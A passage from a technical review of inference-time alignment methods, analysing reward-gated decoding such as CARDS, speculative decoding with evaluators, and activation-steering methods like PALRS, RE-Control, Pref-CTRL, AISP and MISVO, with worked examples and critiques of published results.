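The threshold rises with the number of tokens written, $t$, because longer prefixes score higher on average:

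$$\tau(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{n}(r^\star - r_0), \qquad r_0 = (1-\alpha)\, r(x) + \alpha\, r^\star$$

Here $r(x)$ is the evaluator's score for the prompt alone, $r^\star$ is the score the developer wants the finished answer to reach, and $n$ is the full length. The constant $\alpha$ sets where the threshold starts between the two scores. Li and colleagues start the threshold above the prompt's score because they consider early segments more important to the final result.

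Suppose the prompt scores 0, the goal is 3, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the full length is 128 tokens. The threshold starts at 1.5 and rises steadily to 3 at token 128, so at token 32 it is $1.5 + 0.25 \times 1.5 = 1.875$. A segment that brings the score to 1.2 is 0.675 short of the threshold. With $\beta = 0.7$, it passes with probability $e^{-0.675/0.7}$, or 38%.

### What the threshold guarantees

Li and colleagues write that their choice of threshold ensures rewards no lower than $\tau$. The 38% shows that it doesn't, since segments below the threshold are often accepted. How often this happens depends on what the model tends to write. Suppose that at token 32 it produces segments with three possible scores, in the invented proportions below.

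| Score after the segment | Share of the model's draws | Kept by a hard threshold | Kept by the CARDS rule | Share under exact weights $e^{r/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 31% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 0% | 60% | 41% |
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 9% | 6% |
| Average draws needed | | 10 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

Under the CARDS rule, 69% of the segments that the program keeps score below 1.875. The rule guarantees a minimum score only as $\beta$ approaches 0, where it becomes a hard threshold and the program needs three times as many draws. Even then, the minimum is the threshold at the point where the answer ends, so an answer that stops after 64 tokens needs to score only 2.25, not the goal of 3.

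Published measurements also show that text can score below the goal. Li and colleagues tried 15 values of $\beta$ with each of three goals, and the mean score reached the goal in 8 of the 45 combinations. With a goal of 8.5, the mean peaked at 8.71 when $\beta = 0.7$ and fell to 3.50 when $\beta = 2$.

Some of these figures are hard to explain. The mean of 3.50 is lower than the 5.80 that the same model scored with no gate in the main test, even though the rule never favours low-scoring segments. In a separate test with the same goal, a hard threshold reached 9.01, while $\beta = 0.1$, which is nearly as strict, reached only 7.85 and took more computation. The same settings gave 8.30 in one test and 8.71 in another, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The measurements still support the recommended range for $\beta$ of about 0.5 to 0.8.

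### Why the samples are not exact

CARDS borrows its rule from rejection sampling, which can draw exactly from the ideal distribution $\pi^*$. The gate departs from it in three ways.

The threshold is lower than the highest score a segment could get. In the table, a segment that scores 2.5 should be $e^{1.3/0.7} = 6.4$ times as likely to pass as one that scores 1.2, but it is only 2.6 times as likely because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would restore the exact proportions, but it would take 5.3 draws instead of 3.1.

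The gate also uses the evaluator's partial score where the exact rule requires the soft value, which accounts for how the answer could continue. Suppose the model writes two openings equally often, and both score 2.0. After the first, every ending scores 3. After the second, 10% of endings score 3 and the rest score 0. The gate is equally likely to accept either opening, but at $\beta = 0.7$ the ideal distribution makes the first about nine times as likely as the second. Once the gate has accepted the second opening, it can only redraw endings until one passes, which may still give a good answer but takes far more draws.

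Finally, longer segments face a higher threshold. In the example, the threshold rises by 0.23 over 20 tokens, which cuts a below-threshold segment's chance of passing by 28%. This penalty is useful if the evaluator gives text higher scores just for being longer, but the ideal distribution contains no such penalty. The same loop would be exact if it used true soft values and a single threshold at least as high as the highest of them.

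### Speed and quality

Li and colleagues tested CARDS on two models from 2023, a fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each steered by a 7-billion-parameter evaluator. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 rated the answers, which were at most 128 tokens long, out of 10. The methods compared included TreeBoN, which grows several branches of an answer and prunes those with low scores.

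| Method | Llama: minutes per 100 answers | Llama: GPT-4 rating | Mistral: minutes per 100 answers | Mistral: GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | | 5.26 | | 7.05 |
| Best-of-20 | 234.7 | 5.80 | 236.7 | 7.45 |
| ARGS | 238.7 | 5.82 | 244.3 | 7.57 |
| TreeBoN | 96.2 | 6.05 | 63.4 | 7.58 |
| CARDS | 75.8 | 6.28 | 48.4 | 7.65 |

CARDS took 68% less time than best-of-20 with Llama and 80% less with Mistral. The times for best-of-20 work out to about 55 milliseconds per model call, which suggests that the program generated the 20 answers one after another. A server can generate them in parallel, so the gap in waiting time would be smaller in practice. CARDS would still save tokens, since it generated about 830 per answer with Llama, compared with 2,560 for best-of-20.

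Steering improves quality, but by much less than it raises the score. Mistral's average score under the evaluator used for steering rose from 5.05 to 12.49, while its GPT-4 rating rose by 0.6 points. Li and colleagues also scored Mistral's answers with the Llama evaluator, which had played no part in steering them, and the average rose only from 6.05 to 6.14. In the opposite test, Llama's average under the Mistral evaluator rose from 1.58 to 3.89, so the gain can carry over to an evaluator that wasn't used for steering.

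The paper's headline figure of over 90% "win-ties" counts ties as wins for CARDS. With Llama, the figure was 99% against the unsteered model, as judged by GPT-4, but 64% against a model trained by reinforcement learning.

The gate did little to stop the models from complying with harmful requests. A GPT-4o judge found that Llama complied with all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench without steering and with 93% of them under CARDS. Llama wrote almost no refusals without steering, so the gate had few to accept. Mistral's compliance rate fell from 71% to 63%.

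### Reweighting tokens instead of redrawing

A program can also apply the score before it draws anything. It scores each candidate for the next token, multiplies the token's probability by a factor that grows with the score, and draws from the result:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{r(x,\, y_{<t} v)/\beta}$$

This graded form of the gate goes back to ARGS and Controlled Decoding. A redrawing gate with a threshold high enough to avoid the cap would produce the same proportions. Unlike redrawing, reweighting needs a score for every candidate in advance, which is feasible for the 40 most likely tokens but not for all possible segments.

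The graded form and a hard threshold behave differently in several situations, which the proportions from the first table can illustrate:

- If several candidates pass, a hard threshold leaves their relative odds alone. With the threshold at 1.0, candidates scoring 2.5 and 1.2 both pass, and the better one gets only 17% of the probability because the model writes it less often. Reweighting at $\beta = 0.7$ gives it 53%.
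- If every candidate passes, a hard threshold changes nothing, while reweighting still shifts probability towards the best.
- If none passes, a hard threshold has nothing to return, while reweighting always produces a token.

A hard threshold suits a minimum standard if the developer has calibrated the score. To favor better text over worse, the developer can use reweighting, which isn't affected by the scores' arbitrary zero point.

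Recent token-level evaluators have mostly made reweighting cheaper. With the one-pass evaluator of Rashid and colleagues, the program no longer has to limit itself to a short list of candidates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, use a small language model as the evaluator and multiply its next-token probabilities into those of a larger model that answers questions about images:

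$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ sets the evaluator's influence. Suppose the large model gives "green" a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.4 for the colour of a traffic light, while the evaluator gives them 0.1 and 0.8. At $\lambda = 1$, "red" gets 86% of the two words' combined probability, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it gets 69%.

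The evaluator in the main tests has 1.5 billion parameters and trained in 0.4 hours. Its preference labels were produced without human raters. The large model answered each question about several altered copies of an image and merged its answers, and the merged answer was labeled as better than the original. With LLaVA-1.5, an open model of 7 or 13 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report gains of 8.6% on MMVet, a test of general visual ability, and 6.7% on POPE, a test of whether the model describes objects that aren't in the image. These benchmarks measure accuracy, so they give little evidence of whether people would prefer the answers.

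In the latest comparison on preferences over ordinary text, Chittepu and colleagues tested three token-level methods on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B: ARGS, the prefix-trained evaluator of Rashid and colleagues, and a version of Controlled Decoding. They used separate 7-billion-parameter evaluators to score the Llama answers to 1,024 prompts for helpfulness and harm. All three methods scored below the unsteered model on helpfulness, although their answers were less harmful.

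With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Controlled Decoding did much better, while the other two still did poorly on helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its lead to its value function, which doesn't assume that a fragment deserves the same label as the full answer. For baselines without public code, including Controlled Decoding, they used language models to write the code and then reviewed it. The original Controlled Decoding program might perform differently.

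### Spending more draws on the opening

CARDS makes extra draws wherever a segment fails, whereas *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) plans the number of draws in advance. It divides the answer into blocks of equal length, draws a set number of candidates for each block, and keeps the one with the highest score. No candidate has to pass a threshold, so the process always finishes within the planned number of draws. It compares candidates at the same position, so it needs no calibration.

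The main schedule starts with many candidates and cuts the number by a constant factor from block to block. One example compares the schedules $[6, 3, 2, 1]$ and $[3, 3, 3, 3]$, which both generate 12 blocks in total. For a pep talk to a discouraged teenager, the first schedule produces a warmer opening, chosen from six candidates, and the later blocks build on it.

Front-loading the draws helps only if the opening affects the final score much more than later blocks do. Suppose each block adds a normally distributed amount to the final score. The best of six draws is then on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, the best of two 0.56, and a single draw 0. If all four blocks vary equally, the even schedule of three draws per block gains 3.4 standard deviations in total, while the front-loaded schedule of six, three, two and one gains only 2.7. Front-loading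 gains more once the standard deviation of the first block's contribution exceeds about 2.7 times that of each later block. A developer can estimate these standard deviations by redrawing one block at a time and measuring how much the final score changes.

In the published tests, openings did seem to matter that much. Across four datasets, the decreasing schedule beat the even one, which beat an increasing one. Quamar and colleagues also compared the decreasing schedule with best-of-30 on eight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with both methods generating the same number of tokens. GPT-4.1 judged each method's answers against unsteered ones, and the decreasing schedule had the higher win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, for example, it beat the unsteered answers 78.0% of the time, while best-of-30 beat them 68.7% of the time.

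These figures reflect both block-by-block selection and the schedule, so they overstate the effect of front-loading alone. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, some win rates are below 50%. The metric counts ties as losses, and ties are likely when both answers are right or both are wrong.

The method suits tasks involving harmful requests or sentiment, where the first sentence often sets the direction of the rest of the answer. Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that a plot twist in a story or the return statement of a program may matter more than the opening, and they suggest other schedules for such tasks.

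### A gate between a small model and a large one

When a segment fails, a different model can write its replacement. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), a small model drafts each step of a solution and an evaluator scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the step stays; otherwise, a large model writes a new one. The evaluator is a process reward model, which judges whether a reasoning step is sound, and the tests used mathematics and science questions. A preference evaluator could take its place, but these results don't show how well that would work.

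The method takes its name from speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a large model without changing what it writes. Sharma (2026) describes the standard version in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*. A small model proposes a token $v$ from its distribution $q$, and the program accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$, where $p$ is the large model's distribution. If the program rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the positive part of $p - q$, rescaled to sum to one.

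Suppose the small model writes continuation A 40% of the time and continuation B 60% of the time, while the large model writes each 50% of the time. The program always accepts A, since $0.5/0.4$ is above 1, and accepts B with probability $0.5/0.6$. Of all drafts, 40% are accepted as A and 50% are accepted as B. The remaining 10% are rejected, and the correction replaces them all with A because only A is more likely under the large model than under the small one. The final proportions are therefore 50% each, the same as the large model's.

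Now let an evaluator decide, with scores of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B and a threshold of 0.7. The program keeps every A and rejects every B, which is 60% of the drafts. The large model then writes half of those as A and half as B. A ends up with $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$, and B with 30%. In general, the output is a mixture:

$$P(y) = \omega(r(y))\, q(y) + \nu\, p(y), \qquad \nu = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\omega(r)]$$

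Here $\omega$ is the probability that the gate accepts a step with score $r$, and $\nu$ is the share of steps that the large model has to write. The acceptance test doesn't use $p$, so nothing restores the large model's proportions.

The change can be an improvement. In the example, the average score is 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the large model and 0.66 for the small one. But if the evaluator wrongly gave B a score of 0.8, every draft would pass and the output would be the small model's alone. Ordinary speculative decoding avoids this weakness because it uses no evaluator. It isn't always exact in practice either, because common software libraries offer looser acceptance rules that run faster, as Sharma points out.

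*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding* reports up to 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations than the large target model alone, and average accuracy up to 3.5 points above that of ordinary speculative decoding. A large saving requires a target much bigger than the evaluator, because the evaluator reads every draft. One configuration in the paper pairs a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model with a target and an evaluator of 7 billion parameters each, so the evaluator alone performs about as many operations per token as the target would.

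The formal guarantee is also weak. If the large model's average score is at least the small model's, the mixture scores no worse than the small model. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, object that this allows for no improvement at all and doesn't constrain the output distribution. Their method draws $n$ drafts and adds a correction to each score:

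$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The program then picks a draft with probability proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. The correction cancels the effect of sampling drafts from the small model, so with enough drafts the choice follows the large model's distribution weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is the ideal distribution for that step. If the chosen draft's corrected score is below a threshold, the large model writes $n$ candidates, and the program chooses among them by the uncorrected score. The large model has to process every draft, but that takes one pass per draft, whereas writing a draft takes one pass per token.

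"Enough" can be a very large number. For scores between 0 and 1, a KL divergence from the ideal of at most $\varepsilon$ is certain when

$$n \ge \frac{(\chi^2 + 1)\, e^{2/\beta} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the large model's distribution is from the small model's. With $\chi^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 131 drafts at $\beta = 1$ but about 420,000 at $\beta = 0.2$. The theorem also leaves out the threshold, which Geuter and colleagues added because it improved results. Using Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and of 1.7 and 14 billion, they report higher accuracy than reward-guided speculative decoding. The method also cut waiting time by up to 28%.

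Other successors change when the program calls the large model. *SPECS* (2025) starts with the large model and switches to drafts when scores are high. *Arbitrage* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold, because a low score triggers a call to the large model even when the large model would do no better on that step. On a problem too hard for either model, a fixed threshold would call the large model at every step and gain little. *Arbitrage* instead estimates the large model's expected advantage and uses that to decide when to switch.

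*From Tokens to Steps* (2026) replaces the external evaluator with signals from inside the models, which avoids the computation needed to run it. *Vanguard* (2026) treats these designs as one scheme in which the score can come from the large model, a process reward model, or the small model's assessment of its own draft. A confidence signal makes the gate faster but, as with layer-level exits, doesn't measure what people prefer.

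### When nothing passes

The published algorithm for CARDS redraws each segment until one passes, with no limit on the number of draws. The average number of draws is one divided by the chance of passing, so the waiting time depends on the worst segment. If every available continuation is 3 points below the threshold, each draw passes 1.4% of the time at $\beta = 0.7$, and the program needs 73 draws on average. At $\beta = 0.1$ it would need about ten trillion. A rising threshold makes long waits more likely, because the gate may accept a mediocre opening early and later require a score that no continuation of it can reach. Under a hard threshold, if the model always picks its most likely token and the resulting segment fails, the program would redraw that same segment forever.

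Some segments can also take much longer than the average suggests. In the first table, the CARDS rule needs an average of 3.1 draws per segment, but 2% of segments need more than ten. An answer with eight segments has about a 16% chance of including at least one that needs more than ten. The program can shorten these waits by drawing several candidates in parallel and keeping the first in order that passes. This leaves the proportions unchanged but generates some text that is never used.

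The usual fallback is to cap the number of redraws and accept the best candidate so far, as in the blockwise samplers that Quamar and colleagues describe. The cap keeps generation from stalling, but the accepted text may score below the threshold. If each draw has a 32% chance of passing, 20 draws will almost never all fail, but if the chance is 5%, all 20 will fail 36% of the time.

For style or helpfulness, the best of 20 candidates is usually good enough. If the gate exists to block harmful text, even the best candidate may be harmful, so it is safer to end the answer and return a fixed refusal. If the problem is in the opening, deleting several segments and restarting from an earlier point can help more than further redraws, but the program must also limit restarts. Handing the segment to a larger model, as in the speculative methods, works only if that model writes better text at that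 point. Developers should log how often each fallback runs, because a high rate means that the model can't reach the threshold or that the score is badly calibrated at that position.

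## Activation steering: changing hidden states to raise the score

When good passages are too rare for a gate to find, activation steering can make them more common by adding a vector to the model's hidden states. The methods differ mainly in when they incorporate preference information into that vector.

| Methods | When preferences affect the vector | The vector during one answer |
|---|---|---|
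| PALRS, BiPO, RePS | Before the prompt arrives | The same at every token |
| RE-Control, Pref-CTRL | At every token | Recomputed from the current hidden state |
| AISP, MISVO | After each batch of complete answers | One for each position, revised between batches |

### Vectors fixed in advance

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, describe PALRS, which builds a vector from 100 preference pairs without training anything:

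1. The program runs the model on each preferred answer and each rejected one, leaving out the question. It records the hidden states in layers from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, at the formatting tokens that the chat template places after the text.
2. For each layer and token position, it averages the hidden states of the preferred answers, $\mu^+$, and of the rejected ones, $\mu^-$. The candidate vector is the difference, $r = \mu^+ - \mu^-$.
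3. It picks the candidate with the largest dot product with the average preferred state.
4. It stretches that vector to the length of $\mu^+$, multiplies it by a strength $c$, and adds the result at the chosen layer for every token.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the averages are (3, 1) for preferred answers and (2, 1) for rejected ones. The difference is (1, 0), because the second coordinate is the same in both averages. The average preferred state has length 3.16, so at $c = 0.5$ the program adds half that length in the direction of the difference, or (1.58, 0). This moves the state further than the distance between the two averages, which is 1.

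The selection rule in step 3 has a flaw. La Cava and Tagarelli derive it as a search for the layer with the longest projection onto the average preferred state. A projection's length is the dot product divided by the length of $\mu^+$, but their final formula leaves out that division. Hidden states in different layers have different lengths, so the two versions can pick different layers.

In tests on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, a vector built from mathematics pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K for every model. Llama 8B went from 72% to 82% and OLMo 7B from 75% to 77%. A vector built from coding pairs raised scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 2 points (Llama 8B) to 10 points (Llama 1B). Building the mathematics vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which changes the model's weights.

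These figures use the best setting for each model, so they probably overstate what a developer would get from a strength chosen in advance. The range of useful strengths is narrow. Mistral 7B and Llama 1B got worse at strengths as low as 0.4 to 0.6, and oversteering was most visible at 1.0 in all five models. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest tuning the strength on preference pairs set aside for the purpose. They tested only whether answers were correct, so the results don't show whether people would prefer a steered model's open-ended writing.

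BiPO and RePS train their vectors on preference pairs. Each BiPO training step either adds or subtracts the vector, and the optimiser adjusts it so that adding it makes preferred answers relatively more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. Training takes more computation than averaging, but it tests the vector's effect on the text while the vector is being learned. PALRS relies on the assumption that the direction separating two groups of answers will also turn one kind into the other.

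None of these methods forms a feedback loop. If the vector was learned from pairs in which labellers preferred refusals, the program would push the model towards refusing the bank-account prompt and just as hard towards refusing a question about cooking. It would also keep pushing after the model has refused. To avoid this, the program needs a separate rule for when to add the vector and how strongly.

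### Following the gradient of a value function

RE-Control (2024) uses a value function to compute a new vector for every token. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) introduced a similar idea in 2019, using the gradient of a small attribute model, such as a sentiment classifier, to shift GPT-2's stored activations at each step. PPLM had to compute that gradient through the language model itself. RE-Control's value function takes the hidden state as input, so the gradient passes only through that small network.

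Before each token, the program repeatedly moves the vector $u$ in the direction that raises the estimate fastest:

$$u^{(k+1)} = u^{(k)} + \alpha\, \nabla V_\phi\big(h_t + u^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $V_\phi$ is the value function and $\alpha$ is the step size. After the last step, the program adds $u$ to the hidden state and draws the token. Suppose the gradient keeps a constant direction and a length of 0.1. With 100 steps of size 0.5, the program moves the state by $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5$ units and raises the estimate by $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. If the gradient were twice as long, the state would move 10 units and the estimate would rise by 2.

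The rule contains no KL penalty, so only the step size and the number of steps limit how far the program moves the hidden states. The right step size depends on the scale of the evaluator's scores. If a developer doubled every score and retrained the value function, its gradients would be twice as long and the same settings would steer twice as far.

A higher estimate may not mean better text. The value function was trained on hidden states that occur naturally, and 100 steps of gradient ascent can produce states that never do. The estimate keeps rising for those states, but the value function's training gives no reason to expect it to be accurate.

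### The three losses of Pref-CTRL

Pref-CTRL keeps RE-Control's update rule and changes how the value function learns. RE-Control uses only a regression loss with temporal-difference targets, so the evaluator's score enters only at the last position. *Pref-CTRL* adds two losses that use preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \text{target}_t\big)^2}_{\text{regression}} \; \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(V_\phi(s^{w}) - V_\phi(s^{l})\big)}_{\text{margin}} \; + \; \underbrace{\big(V_\phi(s_N) - V_\phi(s^{w})\big)^2}_{\text{regulariser}}$$

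Here $s_t$ is the model's state at position $t$ of its own answer, and $s_N$ is the last state. The states $s^w$ and $s^l$ come from the ends of the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset. The margin loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the value function. The regulariser is meant to prevent over-optimisation by pulling the value of the model's own answer towards that of the preferred one.

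The regulariser can conflict with the regression. Suppose the evaluator scores the model's answer at −4 and the value function estimates −2 for the preferred answer. The regression pulls the last estimate towards −4, while the regulariser pulls it towards −2. In the formula, the regression is an average over all $N$ positions, so in a 200-token answer the last position has 1/200 of the regulariser's weight. If the preferred answer's value stayed at −2, the estimate would settle at about −2.01. The network would then no longer predict the final score, although its gradient might still point in a useful direction.

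The tests used Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-8B, with UltraRM as the evaluator. The program took 100 gradient steps per token. The step size was 0.5, except on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers ranked by users' votes, where it was 1. Answers could be up to 256 tokens long, which would take 25,600 gradient steps. The value function has three layers and about 34 million weights, so 100 forward and backward passes take roughly 13 billion operations. Generating a token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations, so steering nearly doubles the arithmetic.

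### Results against RE-Control and DPO

Three language models judged whether each answer was better than the one people had preferred in the dataset. The table lists the win rates in percent, first from Llama-3.3-70B, then from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled into Llama, and then from GPT-5.1.

| Dataset and model | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 |
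| SHP, Hermes | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 |

Pref-CTRL beats RE-Control in all 12 comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The average lead is 2.1 points with Llama as the judge and 0.6 points with GPT-5.1. The largest lead, 6.7 points on SHP with Vicuna, shrinks to 0.2 with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

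*Pref-CTRL* marks many of these gaps as statistically significant at the 5% level, but some of the marks can't be right if each figure comes from one answer per prompt. One marked gap, 53.7% against 53.5%, is a net difference of two answers on 1,000 test prompts. Even if the judge's verdicts differed on only two prompts and Pref-CTRL won both, chance would produce that result 25% of the time, far above the 5% threshold. Two other gaps of 0.2 points are also marked as significant, while a gap of 0.6 points on SHP with Hermes isn't.

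The 12 comparisons aren't independent, since the judges read the same answers and two of them are built on Llama. The comparisons support a small improvement, and a clear improvement only for Vicuna on SHP with the Llama-based judges.

It's also unclear which part of the method helps. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the margin loss alone lowered the win rate in three of the four settings. The regulariser alone, tested on SHP with Vicuna, lowered the average score from −2.65 to −2.88. Only the two together gave consistent gains. On two further datasets, without retraining the value function, the combined version beat RE-Control by about 2 points.

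DPO beat Pref-CTRL by 2.2 to 6.6 points in all four settings with GPT-5.1 as the judge. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, all three judges preferred DPO's answers, although the evaluator UltraRM gave them a lower average score than Pref-CTRL's (−5.59 against −5.29). UltraRM also supplied the value function's training targets, so its ranking favours methods that steer towards higher UltraRM scores.

The developers varied the step size and the number of steps on HH-RLHF with Hermes. The evaluator's average score for the finished text peaked near their chosen settings and fell beyond them, even though the program was still raising the value function's estimate.

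Kanai and colleagues reran RE-Control and got much worse results. With Llama-3-8B on SHP, RE-Control averaged −9.28 under UltraRM, compared with −2.38 for best-of-1,024. One reason is that RE-Control writes a single answer, while best-of-1,024 picks from 1,024. Another is that steering hardly changed the model, with a KL divergence of only 0.17 over a whole answer.

With a different evaluator, Eurus, RE-Control failed in the opposite way. Gemma-3-4B's answers on HH-RLHF collapsed into repetition, with a diversity of about 0.00003 on a scale where 1 means that no short sequence of tokens repeats. Eurus's scores have a much wider range than UltraRM's, so the gradients may have been far too large for the step size. The two published runs of RE-Control with Vicuna and UltraRM on SHP averaged −2.65 and −5.67, so the method's results depend heavily on the set-up.

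### Finding a vector with random noise

AISP, the method of Kanai and colleagues, needs no value function. It searches for a good sequence of vectors separately for each prompt, with one vector $u_t$ for each position in the answer:

1. The program draws 32 sequences of random vectors, normally distributed around the current $u$, which starts at zero.
2. It writes one answer with each sequence, always taking the most likely token, so the noise is the only source of variation.
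3. The evaluator scores the 32 complete answers.
4. The program replaces $u$ with a weighted average of the 32 noise sequences, giving more weight to those that led to high scores.
5. After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 answers.

If $v^i$ is the noise behind answer $i$ and $r_i$ is its score, the weights are

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{r_i}{\beta} - \frac{\gamma}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t^\top v_t^i\right)$$

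where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The second term lowers the weight of noise that pushes further in the direction the vectors have already taken.

In the first round $u$ is zero, so the weights depend only on the scores. With three answers scoring 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The average is therefore mostly the noise that produced the top-scoring answer, including the many components of that noise that had nothing to do with the score. In directions that don't affect the score, the average of the three keeps about 87% of the length of a single random vector. Each round adds more of this irrelevant noise, which may be why AISP's vectors grow so long.

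The restraint on that growth is also weak. The KL-penalised objective implies $\gamma = 1$, but Kanai and colleagues relaxed this requirement for numerical stability and chose settings with $\gamma$ at 0.001 or below. In effect, the penalty now measures distance from a point close to the current $u$ instead of from the unsteered model.

AISP scored higher on average than ordinary best-of-1,024 in all 12 combinations of model, evaluator and dataset. Kanai and colleagues describe the largest improvement, from −2.38 to −1.39, as about 40%. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so the percentage means little and the gap of 0.99 is more useful. For a gap of that size, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer AISP's answer 73% of the time. When GPT-4 compared the answers, AISP won 55% of the comparisons that weren't draws. Across all 12 combinations, GPT-4 favoured AISP in nine, best-of-N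 in one, and neither in two.

The gain also depends on whether the same reward model steers and scores the final answers. UltraRM scored the final answers in every test. AISP's average lead over best-of-N was 0.53 when UltraRM also steered, but only 0.20 when Eurus steered.

AISP starts out behind best-of-N and overtakes it only after many rounds. With half the budget, it was ahead in only 7 of the 12 combinations. Each AISP round has to wait for the previous round's scores, whereas best-of-N can write all its answers at once if the hardware allows.

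### Using scored drafts to compute a gradient

MISVO, short for Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization, is the draft-to-draft method of Entesari and colleagues. Like AISP, it keeps one vector per position and revises them after each batch of complete answers. But it samples tokens in the usual way and uses the model's own probabilities to work out which direction would have made the better answers more likely. For a batch of $K$ answers with scores $R_i$, the update is

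$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i - \bar{R}_i)\, W^\top\big(e_{y_t^i} - p_t^i\big) - \beta F_t u_t\right]$$

The term $\bar{R}_i$ is the average score of the other answers in the batch, so an answer counts as good only if it scores above that average. The vector $p_t^i$ holds the probabilities of all tokens at position $t$, and $e_{y_t^i}$ has a 1 for the token that the program drew and 0 elsewhere. The difference $e_{y_t^i} - p_t^i$ is the direction in which to change the logits to make this token more likely, and the transpose of the output matrix $W$ converts it into a change to the hidden state. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\beta F_t u_t$ comes from the penalty described below.

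The bank-account prompt gives a small example with $K = 2$. The refusal scored 8.19 and the explanation −0.50, so their score differences are 8.69 and −8.69. At the first position, "Never" has a probability of 0.27 and "Hackers" 0.73. For the refusal, $e - p$ is (0.73, −0.73), and for the explanation it is (−0.27, 0.27). Multiplying each vector by its answer's score difference gives two vectors that both favor "Never", and their average is (4.3, −4.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, and assuming that the two tokens' rows of $W$ are perpendicular and of length 1, one update raises the probability of "Never" from 27% to 47%.

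Real batches give a much noisier signal. Every token in a good answer gets the same credit, including words that had no influence on the score. Each vector is also tied to a token position, so the program adds the same $u_{40}$ at the fortieth token of every answer in a batch, even if that token starts a sentence in one answer and ends a word in another. RE-Control's vector instead depends on the hidden state, and therefore on what the model has just written.

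### A penalty that follows the probabilities

A simple way to restrain the vectors is to penalise their squared length. But two vectors of equal length can have very different effects, since one may reverse the model's choice of token while the other changes nothing. Entesari and colleagues derive a penalty from the KL divergence instead. For a small vector,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u_t^\top F_t u_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{Var}_{v \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(W u_t)_v\big]$$

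$F_t$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction of steering. On the right-hand side, $W u_t$ lists how much the vector raises or lowers each token's logit, and the penalty is half the variance of those changes, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, softmax gives the same probabilities and the penalty is zero.

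Take three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a vector that raises only the second token's logit, by 0.5. The variance is $0.5^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04$, so the penalty is 0.020. The exact KL divergence is 0.024. Larger changes make the approximation worse:

| Rise in the second logit | Penalty | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 1.0 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
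| 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 5.0 | 2.00 | 1.45 |

As the change grows, the penalty is too low at first and too high later. It becomes too high because it grows with the square of the change, while the exact value can't exceed $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$, which it would reach if the second token became certain.

The penalty works poorly for rare tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and steering raises its logit by 10. The token's probability rises to about 2%, and the exact KL divergence is 0.19, but the penalty is only 0.00005, almost 4,000 times smaller. Large boosts to improbable words can make text incoherent, and the penalty does little to discourage them.

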